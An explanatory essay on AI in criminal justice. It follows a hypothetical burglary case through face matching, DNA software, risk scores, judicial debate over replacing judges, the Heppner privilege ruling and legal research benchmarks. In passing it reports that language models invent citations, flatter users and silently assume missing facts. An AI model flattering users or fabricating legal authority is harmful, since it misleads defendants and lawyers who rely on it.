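# Human legal judgement and the limits of AI in criminal cases

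## Where AI outputs enter a criminal case

Criminal justice systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) at almost every step from investigation to final appeal. Police use it to search photographs for a suspect's face, lawyers use it to find precedents and draft arguments, and some judges see its estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *AI in our Justice System*, a report for the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, Adams Bhatti (2025) noted that at least one British judge had put a ChatGPT summary of the law into a judgment, and that US judges routinely use AI risk assessments in bail and sentencing. An AI output is anything an AI system produces that someone relies on in a case, whether a paragraph, a number or a name.

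Many senior judges hold that AI outputs can help a qualified lawyer or judge but cannot replace one, and that a person must evaluate them. Whether the judges are right depends a good deal on which output is involved and who has to act on it. A hypothetical burglary case gives an idea of how much both can vary.

### One burglary, from the break-in to the appeal

At 2:40 one morning, somebody forces open the back door of a pharmacy in an American city and steals cash and a box of opioid tablets. A camera over the door records a man's face for about four seconds. He drops his crowbar on the way out.

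A detective runs a still from the video through a face-recognition program, which compares it with several hundred thousand booking photographs (the pictures police take after an arrest). The program returns twenty candidates, each with a match score that rates how similar the two faces are. The top candidate is Ray Dolan, 34, who has one old conviction for theft. The detective must decide whether she has grounds to arrest him. US law requires probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime. Probable cause is more than a hunch and much less than proof, and the courts have refused to define it as a percentage.

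A candidate list is a weak basis for an arrest. In *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, MacKenzie (2026), a retired judge writing with the prosecutor David Wallace, accepts a face match as a lead for investigators. He wants a full analysis of its reliability, disclosure to the defence and a real chance for the defence to test it before a prosecutor offers the same match at trial as proof of identity. But leads tend to become evidence. The detective puts Dolan's photograph in a line-up of six, and a night cleaner who saw a man running picks him out. The case now has an eyewitness who would never have seen Dolan's picture without the program.

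The officer who makes the arrest wears a body camera. A language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next, turns the recorded audio into a draft police report, and the officer reads it, edits it and signs. (Forecasting software may also have shaped the patrol schedule that night. Such a forecast concerns streets, though, and nobody will offer it in court against Dolan.)

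The prosecutor receives the report and the match and must decide whether to charge Dolan, and with what. Probable cause is again the legal minimum in the United States, although a careful prosecutor also asks whether the case would succeed at trial. Prosecutors in England and Wales have to ask that, because their code requires a "realistic prospect of conviction". By now the police hold doorbell video from forty houses and the contents of Dolan's phone. Lawyers mark a sample of the files as relevant or irrelevant, and review software learns from their marks to sort the rest. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 decision of the US Supreme Court, the prosecution must hand over evidence that favours the accused and could affect the outcome. MacKenzie thinks the software can speed up the search for this evidence but does not change the prosecution's duty. If the software ranks a clip of a different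 man near the bottom and nobody looks at it, the prosecution is still responsible for the failure.

Dolan cannot afford a lawyer. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives him a right to counsel, and since *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) the state must provide a lawyer to any defendant who faces a serious charge and cannot pay. The right begins at his first appearance before a judge. It requires effective help, which he has not had if his lawyer's incompetence may well have lost him the case. He may also refuse the lawyer and defend himself, in which case a chatbot will probably be his main adviser. Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and the senior civil judge in England and Wales, observed in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that in practice every litigant now puts the problem to a chatbot before thinking of a lawyer. Dolan keeps his public defender, who has a hundred other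 files and uses a language model to draft a motion to exclude the line-up. The draft cites six earlier cases, and she must check that all six exist and that each supports the point.

Meanwhile, a judge has to decide whether Dolan goes home until the trial. The papers include a risk score, which uses his record and a few other facts to predict whether he will miss court dates or commit new offences. MacKenzie reads the US Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *United States v. Salerno*, which demanded strong procedural safeguards for pretrial detention, as allowing the score to be one factor among many but never the deciding one. A judge may still be tempted to adopt the score outright, because bail depends on the same two questions. An Indian judge might not get a score. According to The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026), draft regulations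 from the Indian Supreme Court's AI Committee allow AI for scheduling, transcription and translation but bar it from assessing flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility or the credibility of witnesses.

Months later a judge rules on the DNA. The laboratory has found traces of at least three people on the crowbar, too mixed for an analyst to separate by eye. Software has analysed the mixture and reported a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the mixture is if Dolan contributed to it than if a stranger did in his place. The judge decides whether this result is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. If it is admitted, the jury decides its weight, meaning how far to rely on it. If nobody has tested the software on mixtures of three people, that is a reason to exclude the result. If Dolan used to deliver stock to the pharmacy and may have handled a crowbar in its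 storeroom, that affects the weight, because the software could be right about whose DNA it is and the jury could still doubt that he was the burglar.

When a judge treats a doubt about reliability as a matter of weight rather than admissibility, the doubt goes to jurors who have no training in software and have already heard an impressive number. MacKenzie complains that criminal courts have too often done this with forensic and technical evidence, when the judge should have demanded proof of reliability first.

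The jury decides guilt, and it will not see the bail score. It must acquit unless the prosecution has proved every element of burglary beyond reasonable doubt: that someone entered the building unlawfully, that this person meant to commit a crime inside, and that the person was Dolan. This is the highest standard of proof the law uses. US courts generally decline to express it as a percentage, and English judges tell jurors that they must be sure. No match meets the standard alone, because even a perfect match between a man and a crowbar does not show when he held it.

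When a defendant is convicted, the judge often reads a probation officer's report containing another risk score before passing sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such a score in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but warned judges not to treat it as determinative and required them to acknowledge its limits. In England and Wales, the government has announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes, and AI tools for judges, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, pilots have tested AI on summaries, transcripts and chronologies, while assessing evidence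 and exercising discretion remain the judge's responsibility.

The appeal judges review Dolan's trial by reading the transcript, which speech-recognition software may have produced, and the written arguments, which language models may have drafted. They decide whether the trial judge made a legal error that mattered and whether any reasonable jury could have convicted on this evidence. They usually hear no new witnesses, so the DNA software is hard to challenge on appeal if nobody questioned it at trial.

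### Text, matches and predictions

Dolan's file now contains three kinds of AI output: drafted text (the police report, the defence motion and the appeal briefs), matches and measurements (such as the list of faces and the DNA result), and predictions about a person (the bail and sentencing scores). Adams Bhatti sorts the uses of AI by purpose instead (better access, faster process, support for decisions), which suits a policymaker choosing what to fund. For someone who has to check an output, what they can check it against matters more.

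AI-generated text can be checked against its sources. The public defender can find out in an afternoon whether the six cases in her motion exist. With a match, nobody in the courtroom knows the true answer, so confidence has to come from tests of the same program on other samples where somebody did know. A prediction can't be checked against anything on the day of the decision, and if the judge keeps Dolan in jail, nobody will ever learn whether he would have come to court.

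The three also work differently inside. A language model has learned from enormous quantities of text which fragment of a word tends to follow which, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. Many models now search legal databases before they answer, which gives them real material to work from, but they still produce sentences in the same way, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A face-matching program converts each face into a long list of numbers and reports how close two lists are as a score. A person has to choose how high the score must be before anyone takes notice. A points-based risk score is simpler than either. An invented worksheet, for example, might give two points for a missed court date in the past two years and one for a pending charge, then label a total of three or more "high risk". A clerk could do it on paper, and the same facts always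 yield the same total. Adams Bhatti defines AI broadly enough to include rule-based tools like this, though some readers will hesitate to call them AI. Courts face the same difficulty with all of them, because someone must decide what to do with the number. Other risk tools use more complicated formulas, which their vendors often keep secret.

### What "cannot replace" means

John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, devoted his 2023 year-end report to technology in the courts. He chose cautious words about whether machines will replace people there. Nextgov's *Roberts* (2024) quotes him as writing that machines "cannot fully replace key actors in court", and Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Touts AI in Annual Report Avoiding Ethics* (2023) reports his prediction that human judges "will be around for a while".

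Judges elsewhere have since been blunter. Lord Sumption, a retired British Supreme Court justice, argued in June 2026 that AI should never replace human judges (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Several present and former Indian Supreme Court judges made similar arguments that year. N. V. Anjaria accepted that AI can find patterns across hundreds of cases that people would miss, but not that it can decide an individual case (IANS, *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker*, 2026). The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Surya Kant telling his Russian counterpart in Moscow that AI "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion".

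The word "cannot" in that last sentence may mean that AI would do these things badly, that a program has no legal power to do them, or that it should not have that power however well it performs. People who hold the view often switch between these meanings within a single speech, but these are separate claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The competence claim is that AI is not good enough. Sumption makes it when he writes that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", and that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses are part of the work. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, has a more technical list of faults, which Vos summarised in Sydney: poor training data, embedded bias, invented facts and citations, a tone that stays confident until somebody objects, and a tendency to flatter the user. Better models could refute this claim one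 task at a time, and tests can show how far they have done so. Whether a test could settle the point about empathy depends on what Sumption means. If he means that a judge must respond to people as an empathetic person would, a test could in principle find out whether a model does. If he means that the judge must feel something, no test can settle it, and the objection is no longer about competence.

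The role claim is about the office that a judge or lawyer holds. IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026) quotes Dhananjaya Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India: "A human being decides and signs." He argued that no appeal court can hold a language model to account and that a model does not carry a judge's constitutional responsibility. Similarly, Dolan's public defender holds a licence that she can lose and owes him duties of loyalty and confidence. A program would not owe him those duties even if it drafted a better motion than hers. A legislature could change who may hold these offices, but greater accuracy alone could not. Vos thinks the right to a human judicial decision, in criminal cases as in others, is so entrenched that only legislation could remove it.

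According to the legitimacy claim, AI should not decide cases even if it is accurate. Vos (2026) gives the clearest version in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, a speech at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, because he gives up the competence claim at the outset. He assumes that AI will come to decide civil and criminal cases at least as reliably as people do, and far faster, and he thinks it pointless to dwell on the citations that AI invents today. He still wants human judges to make the final decisions that affect people's lives. He argues that people must have a fundamental right to have other humans determine the final outcome, unless they have agreed to something else in advance.

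Sumption's argument from public confidence sounds similar but is easier to test. He predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human being, and surveys or experiments could provide evidence against this. Better models might also weaken the argument indirectly. Vos expects litigants to gain confidence in machine decisions once those decisions prove reliable, and he notes that eBay already settles some 60 million disputes a year, about 90 per cent of them with no human involved. However, much less is at stake in those disputes than in a decision to send someone to prison, and none of this affects Sumption's argument about rights.

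All three claims are compatible with a much smaller profession, and with a judge who signs every decision but does very little judging. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reported that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicted in November 2026 that AI may leave a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to supervise it. Vos admits that he finds it hardest to draw the line between a decision that a machine makes and one that it merely assists. He warns that if a judge is given a thousand machine recommendations, pressure of time and money will lead the judge to approve them.

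## What lawyers and judges do besides answering legal questions

Vos's difficulty in telling whether a machine has made a decision or only assisted with it is greater for some parts of a lawyer's work than for others. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, separate legal tasks, such as reviewing documents, finding precedents and drafting briefs, from legal judgements, such as whether a client is liable or how a case will probably end. They also consider who is using the system, since lawyers can often spot bad answers that members of the public would usually miss. Tasks and judgements are harder to separate in a criminal defence, because much of the lawyer's judgement goes into deciding what the task is.

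### Getting the facts

Ray Dolan's public defender first meets him in a holding cell, a few minutes before his first appearance in court. Suppose he really did deliver stock to the pharmacy for most of a year. He is frightened and assumes that any connection with it will hurt him, so he tells her he has never been inside. He is hiding the one fact that could innocently explain his DNA on the crowbar.

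A chatbot can already conduct a decent interview. It can ask follow-up questions at any hour and in Dolan's first language, and it does not get impatient. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to than a person because they did not feel judged. But the lawyer can make Dolan a legally backed promise to keep what he tells her confidential. She can also question him again after reading the laboratory report.

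If Dolan leaves the delivery job out of a prompt, the model may answer without it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which language models silently assumed the missing facts and answered anyway 41.1 per cent of the time. Lou and Shin, both at Yale Law School, use "legal reasoning" to mean applying the law to a question that someone else has already organised. They use "lawyering" to mean the earlier work of picking the facts that matter out of a confused story and presenting them in a form a court can use. The usual legal benchmarks measure only legal reasoning, because people with legal training wrote the questions. A high score therefore shows roughly the best result a user could hope for, and someone without a lawyer may get a much worse one.

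To illustrate the gap, Lou and Shin gave three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law-school exams. They added noise to the questions without changing the law or the facts. One version had a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. Another placed the question between two blocks of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery, and a third inserted two such sentences between every line of the question and every answer. Accuracy generally fell, though more errors did not always lower it further, and the models' ranking changed.

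This experiment is weak evidence about people like Dolan. Few defendants misspell every fourth word, and none add descriptions of landscapes to their story. They leave out facts, or wrongly believe that a break-in is a burglary only if something is stolen. The models were also small and well behind the best of 2026, and Lou and Shin present the experiment as a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. A better test would give a strong model Dolan's first account and see whether its follow-up questions include whether he had ever worked near the pharmacy.

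Somebody then has to find out whether the story is true. AI agents can search doorbell video from forty houses for a man carrying a crowbar, build a timeline from the location data on Dolan's phone and list the pharmacy's former staff. Someone must also persuade the old storeroom manager to talk, look at where he kept the tools, and testify about what he said if he later changes his story, and software is less suited to these tasks. Even Volokh, who would accept AI judges in principle, treats fact investigation in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) as a separate problem that needs a different kind of program.

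### Choosing a charge

Prosecutors do their own version of this work, and here the objection to AI goes beyond competence. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, a summer 2026 essay in The New Atlantis co-written by a former prosecutor, draws on a case from Albuquerque. In June 2021, someone in a car fired shots near a sheriff's deputy on an interstate. The deputy's dashboard camera recorded the sound but not the shooter. No bullet hit the deputy's car, contrary to early news reports.

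The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder, but in New Mexico attempted first-degree murder requires proof of a deliberate intent to kill, and the state's courts do not presume that intent merely because someone fired a gun. The defence could have argued that the shots were warnings, or that a man who meant to kill from that distance would have hit something. The prosecutor instead chose aggravated assault on a peace officer, which carries a comparable sentence and needs no proof of intent to kill, and won a conviction. The essay warns that Claude and ChatGPT may recommend different charges when given the same news report, and may invent body-camera footage to support them.

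They argue that a charge is an exercise of state power, so somebody must be able to say which legal meanings governed it, defend it in court and correct it if it is wrong. A language model leaves no record of which authorities governed its conclusion, and it cannot take responsibility for the decision. They conclude that a model cannot make an authoritative charging decision, however accurate it becomes.

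The lack of a trail is a weaker objection to AI than it looks. An office could log every document a model consulted, although the log would not fully explain the result. Prosecutors do not leave much of a trail either. The essay concedes that none of the reasoning in the Albuquerque case appeared in the complaint or the indictment, and US courts seldom make a prosecutor explain why she chose one offence over another. The essay also calls for software to give the same result every time on the same facts, but nobody expects two prosecutors to do that.

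Someone must still be able to give the reasons for a decision when a supervisor or judge asks for them. A prosecutor can do that if she works through each element of the offence herself before adopting an AI draft, but not if she signs forty drafts in a morning. The New Atlantis essay also warns that AI could gradually weaken junior prosecutors' judgement, because they learn to judge cases by doing the work that AI now compresses. The essay proposes instead that AI compare charges with the office's approved standards and flag departures, which the prosecutor would then have to justify.

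### Plea offers and cross-examination

Few cases reach a jury. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for about 94 per cent of state convictions and held that defence lawyers must tell their clients about formal plea offers. The client decides whether to accept.

Suppose the prosecutor offers Dolan 18 months. A conviction at trial would mean five years, and his lawyer puts the chance of conviction at 40 per cent. His expected sentence at trial is therefore 24 months (40 per cent of 60), so the offer looks better. A model can do this sum, check the sentencing range and list consequences that a tired lawyer might forget, such as deportation or the loss of public housing. Estimating the chance of conviction is much harder. Records of past burglary trials are a poor guide, because they come from the minority of defendants who did not take a deal.

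Comparing average months may also be the wrong way to decide. Dolan may prefer the risk of five years to a certain 18 months for something he says he did not do. His lawyer has to find out what he can accept and tell him plainly if she thinks he is making a mistake. A model's tendency to flatter its user, one of the faults Andrew Bell lists, would do particular harm in this conversation, as would a lawyer who recommends the plea because she has no time to prepare for a trial.

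At trial, Dolan's lawyer must cross-examine the night cleaner who picked him out of the line-up. Software can compare the cleaner's first statement with her testimony as she gives it and suggest the next question within seconds. The lawyer also watches the jury, and she may drop an otherwise good question because the witness is close to tears. A model with a video feed might learn to do this too, but little published testing shows whether it can. For now, the rules of court would still allow only Dolan or his lawyer to cross-examine the cleaner.

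### What comes with a licence

Koenecke and colleagues argue that society licenses lawyers because clients, like patients, can't easily tell good advice from bad, sometimes even afterwards. They doubt that AI can easily substitute for such regulation.

Dolan's lawyer owes him loyalty, so she may not also represent the man whose face really is on the video. She owes him confidentiality, so if he admits the burglary to her she may not tell the prosecutor. She also owes the court candour, so she may not knowingly misstate the law or present testimony she knows is false. These duties can conflict. After a confession she may still argue that the prosecution has not proved its case, but she may not help Dolan swear that he was at home.

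The Constitution also sets a minimum standard for a defense lawyer's work. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled against a Florida man facing execution for three murders, whose lawyer had done little to gather evidence for the sentencing hearing. The Court held that a defendant who challenges his lawyer's work must prove that it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the errors. That probability can be below 50 percent, as long as it is high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

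*Strickland* sets a low standard for lawyers, because judges start from a strong presumption that the lawyer acted reasonably. If Dolan's lawyer files a motion that relies on a case an AI system made up, Dolan gets a new trial only if a proper motion might well have changed the result. But he can at least claim that his lawyer was ineffective. In *Faretta v. California* (1975), which recognised a defendant's right to represent himself, the Court said that a person who does so cannot later complain that his own defence was ineffective. So if Dolan dismisses his lawyer and relies on a chatbot, he cannot make that claim about the chatbot's mistakes.

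### Heppner's conversations with Claude

In 2025, Bradley Heppner, a Dallas financier who knew he was the target of a federal fraud investigation, used Anthropic's language model Claude to write reports on his possible defences. A large law firm represented him, but his lawyers had not suggested using Claude. FBI agents arrested him that November and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with it.

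His lawyers argued that the prosecution could not read them. They relied on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, rejected both arguments in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He believed he was the first in the country to decide the question.

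Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that alone defeated the privilege claim. He added that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train its models on what users typed and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. He found the question of Heppner's purpose harder, because Heppner had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they had not told him to use Claude, and when the government asked Claude, it replied that it could not give formal legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers later did not make them privileged. The work product argument failed because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect their strategy. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as a highly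 trained professional sometimes does.

A jury convicted Heppner on four counts in May 2026. In October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

Bridget McCormack, a former Chief Justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company builds AI for courts, think Rakoff mistook a tool for a person in his ruling. They argue that Claude cannot testify or decide to betray a secret, and that storing confidential files with a cloud service on similar terms does not destroy their confidentiality. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend the ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. They reply that a model trained on a user's words might one day reproduce them for somebody else, though they admit this risk is theoretical. Their better argument is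 that precedent bound Rakoff on work product, because the federal appeals court above him limits the doctrine in criminal cases to material prepared by lawyers or at their request.

People without lawyers have done better, at least in civil cases. Langan and colleagues describe two employment disputes, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, in which federal courts in Michigan and Colorado protected the AI-assisted work of plaintiffs who represented themselves. The civil rule covers what a party prepares for his or her own case, but a criminal defendant who represents himself may not get the same protection. The federal criminal rules shield a defendant's own papers from pretrial disclosure, but Rakoff held that this did not help Heppner, because agents had seized his papers with a warrant.

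None of these decisions binds other courts, and Congress or a state legislature could create a privilege for conversations with AI. Until one does, Dolan would be wise to ask his lawyer before asking a chatbot, though he may not know that.

### Who must answer for a punishment

Rakoff's ruling supports the role claim because the protection depended on who the adviser was, not on how good the advice was. The legitimacy claim needs more argument. One argument for it is that the state owes reasons to anyone it punishes, and that those reasons count as the state's own only if an official adopts them and must answer for them. On this view, an official has to decide because a program cannot answer for anything.

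The argument's weak point is what an official must do to "adopt" a ruling. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed, and the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee would be formally responsible for every ruling she signed, but nobody can review a hearing transcript properly in five minutes. Adoption offers very little protection if a signature is enough, but requiring the official to think the case through would eliminate most of the time saved.

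Volokh would not require a person to take responsibility for the decision. He proposes that a panel of experts compare an AI judge's opinions with those of about ten average human judges, without knowing which is which. If the panel finds the AI's opinions at least as persuasive as the average human judge's, he sees no good reason not to let it decide cases. (Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have since given a language model an appeal that researchers had earlier given to real judges.) Volokh answers the objection that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones by arguing that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness either. He cites research in which judges' feelings about the parties swayed their decisions even where the law made those feelings irrelevant.

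Persuasiveness is a risky test of a legal opinion in a criminal case, because a persuasive opinion can still get the facts wrong. Volokh recognises this and would test fact-finding for accuracy instead, using staged cases where the organisers know who is lying. But high average accuracy is little comfort to a defendant who thinks the court got his case wrong and wants somebody to explain why.

Supporters of AI judges also point to consistency. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country where a state-run language model decides cases and also gives advisory opinions beforehand. He thinks textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written, are bound to welcome it. Advance warning is valuable when the penalty is prison. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the broader argument that human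 failings justify handing decisions to machines. They think it overlooks the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. A more practical difficulty is that a single model used everywhere could repeat the same mistake in every courtroom, whereas inconsistent judges make different mistakes, some of which other judges will notice.

Any conviction may inflict pain on an innocent person. Chakravarti, who studies juries, argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that people who authorise such a risk should feel its weight and share responsibility for it. A program can output a measure of its uncertainty, but it cannot feel that weight or share that responsibility, so it cannot do a juror's job. Chakravarti draws on the historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to Christian jurors' fear of judging others. Whitman suggests that a unanimous verdict gives jurors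 some moral comfort because twelve people share the responsibility.

Volokh replies that we should want compassionate judgments but needn't insist on compassionate judges. He is more cautious about juries, and accepts that society might let criminal defendants insist on human jurors. Unanimity is probably not essential to Chakravarti's argument, since English courts accept majority verdicts of ten to two. A bigger problem for her is that jury trials are rare. By Volokh's count, fewer than 3 per cent of criminal filings led to a jury trial in the states that reported figures. In cases without a jury, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers would have to feel that weight, often in a hurry.

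Vos goes furthest and claims a fundamental right to a human decision. Huq looked for a justification for such a right and did not find one that held in general. Accuracy does not justify it, because machines often make fewer errors overall on tasks that both people and machines can do. Taking part in one's own case matters, but most defendants do so through a lawyer. A human hearing is not always more dignified, since a stranger may sum up a person's faults in a few hurried minutes. Mercy does not justify the right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy. Huq suggests that people might do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that rests on sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up the idea and adds that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

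Huq had in mind predictions that officials make in large numbers, such as bail decisions, and was not advocating robot juries. He thought machines were unfit for questions with an ethical element, which include much of what happens at a criminal trial, and that the constitutional right to a jury would probably rule out replacing one with a machine. But he was writing in 2020, mainly about software that sorts people into risk groups. Language models now write fluently about blame and proportionate punishment, so people who want to keep them out of verdicts can rely less on the claim that machines can't discuss such things, and have a stronger argument in the question of who ought to decide.

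### A good lawyer or an overloaded one

Volokh compares AI with the average person it would replace. In criminal defence, that person's performance depends heavily on workload. For the *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023), Nicholas Pace and colleagues asked 33 experienced defence lawyers how long a competent defence takes. The panel settled on 57 hours for a mid-level felony and 35 for a low-level one. A US standard from 1973 allowed a lawyer 150 felonies a year, or about 14 hours each.

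If the hundred other files on Dolan's lawyer's desk are all mid-level felonies needing 57 hours each, and she has to finish them within a year, she has 5,700 hours of work. A working year has 2,080 hours, even without holidays, so she can give each client about 21. If research, drafting and watching video took 30 of the 57 hours and AI halved that, each case would need 42 hours, and she could defend about 49 people properly in a year instead of 36. She would still have twice as many clients as she could manage, and the remaining hours would mostly be those she spends with clients and witnesses.

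In civil cases, people often compare AI with no help at all. This is reasonable when, as Koenecke and colleagues note, low-income Americans get too little legal help with more than nine in ten of their substantial civil problems. But the state owes a lawyer to anyone facing a serious criminal charge, so the comparison should be different. A public defender's office thinking of buying software should compare the same overloaded lawyer with and without it. A legislature thinking of giving defendants a program instead of a lawyer should compare the program with a lawyer who has enough time. Otherwise the state could make AI look better by cutting the legal defence budget.

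## How well AI systems research law and decide cases

Legal research is among the first jobs that Dolan's lawyer might give to software. It is also one of the easiest to test, because experts can agree in advance on the answer to a research question, which they can't do for a plea negotiation. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, put 413 such questions to 13 leading models and published the results in October 2026 as *Legal Research Bench*.

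Fifteen practising US attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. Criminal law comes up in 117 of the 413 questions. The questions describe invented situations, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a memorised answer. In a published example, a haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers that stopped working, and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance firm that owns the trailers. Dolan's lawyer might ask whether a court should exclude a line-up when the police used face-recognition software to find the suspect.

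### Every point or nothing

The models worked as agents, meaning they chose their own steps. They could search the web and a free database of court opinions, open pages, store documents and retrieve passages from them later. They had up to three hours per question, though most needed less than one.

For each question, the attorneys listed the points a correct answer must contain, just over nine on average. The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of answers that contain every point. An answer also fails if even one of its links is dead or leads to something other than the authority it names. This source check would not by itself catch a misattributed citation, where the case is real and the link works but the case does not support the point.

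Another language model, GPT-5.4, marked the models' answers. Before relying on it, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark 341 points from those answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 83.4 per cent for the attorneys. It was slightly stricter than the attorneys, so the published scores may be a little low.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9 per cent of the questions fully correctly. With partial credit, it earned 85.4 per cent of the available marks. The weakest model scored 12.6 per cent and 68 per cent on these two measures.

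Some arithmetic helps to explain how one model can have two such different scores. If every answer needs nine points, and a model has the same chance, *p*, of getting each one right regardless of the others, its chance of getting all nine is *p*⁹. For that to equal 43 per cent, *p* must be about 91 per cent. A model could therefore get about 91 per cent of the points right and still give an incomplete answer more than half the time. To give a complete answer nine times out of ten, it would need to get almost 99 per cent of the points right.

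Real mistakes are not independent. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an 85.4 per cent chance of getting each of nine independent points right, it would give a complete answer only about 24 per cent of the time, well below its actual score. Part of the gap arises because some questions need only a few points, and the rest is probably because mistakes cluster, since a model that starts from the wrong statute loses several points at once. This clustering would help Dolan's lawyer if she could tell the sound answers from the bad ones, but the benchmark does not test whether a lawyer can.

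Most of the points the models missed were not trivial. On 29.5 per cent of questions, the models missed at least one of the points that carried the most marks, which include the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3 per cent of answers contained everything required and failed only the source check. A lawyer can catch a bad link in seconds, but a missing exception is much harder to notice because nothing in the answer shows that it is missing.

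Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. The models fully answered 20.4 per cent of these questions and 29.9 per cent of the others. Longer marking lists do not explain the difference. Dolan's lawyer would face such a question if courts had split over line-ups that began with a face match.

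Without the search tools, the average model's score fell by 22.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9 per cent to 8.7 per cent. Every model with tools beat every model without them, so a defendant who asks a chatbot about the law should at least make sure that it is searching. But extra searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 used its tools about 112 times per question and scored 15.5 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 used them about 29 times and scored 42.9 per cent. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 made every required point after 174 steps but failed because it cited no authority.

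Newer models do better than these 13, which date from February to June 2026. By 5 November the live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), covered 91 models, all scored on 208 questions that the company keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8 per cent, and three others scored 55.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8 per cent on the private questions, close to its score on all 413, so they do not seem easier than the full set. The best score has risen by about 12 points in a few months.

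Criminal law is harder than average for most of these models. On the 57 private questions that involve it, the mean score across all 91 models was 27.8 per cent, though that includes many small and outdated ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by more than 11 points overall, but in criminal law they scored 44 and 39 per cent, while Opus 4.8 scored 46. Each question is worth nearly two points, so gaps this small may be chance. Still, the model at the top of the general ranking may not be the best one for a public defender's office.

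### What a lawyer would have scored

Drozdov and colleagues did not give the same questions to lawyers working under the same conditions, so nobody can tell whether 43 or 56 per cent is better or worse than what a client would otherwise get. A specialist with a free afternoon might score 90 per cent, but a public defender with about 21 hours for the whole case might score 30, and then even a flawed model could improve her work. It is also unknown whether lawyers and models miss the same points. If they don't, the two together could do much better than either alone.

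Vals AI did include lawyers in an earlier study, published in October 2025, with 200 different questions. According to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025), the AI tools scored between 74 and 78 per cent and the lawyers averaged 69 per cent. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. These scores combine marks for accuracy, sources and suitability, so they cannot be compared with an all-pass rate. But lawyers who lose almost a third of the marks would presumably fail many all-pass questions too. The study covered ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) but not the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out.

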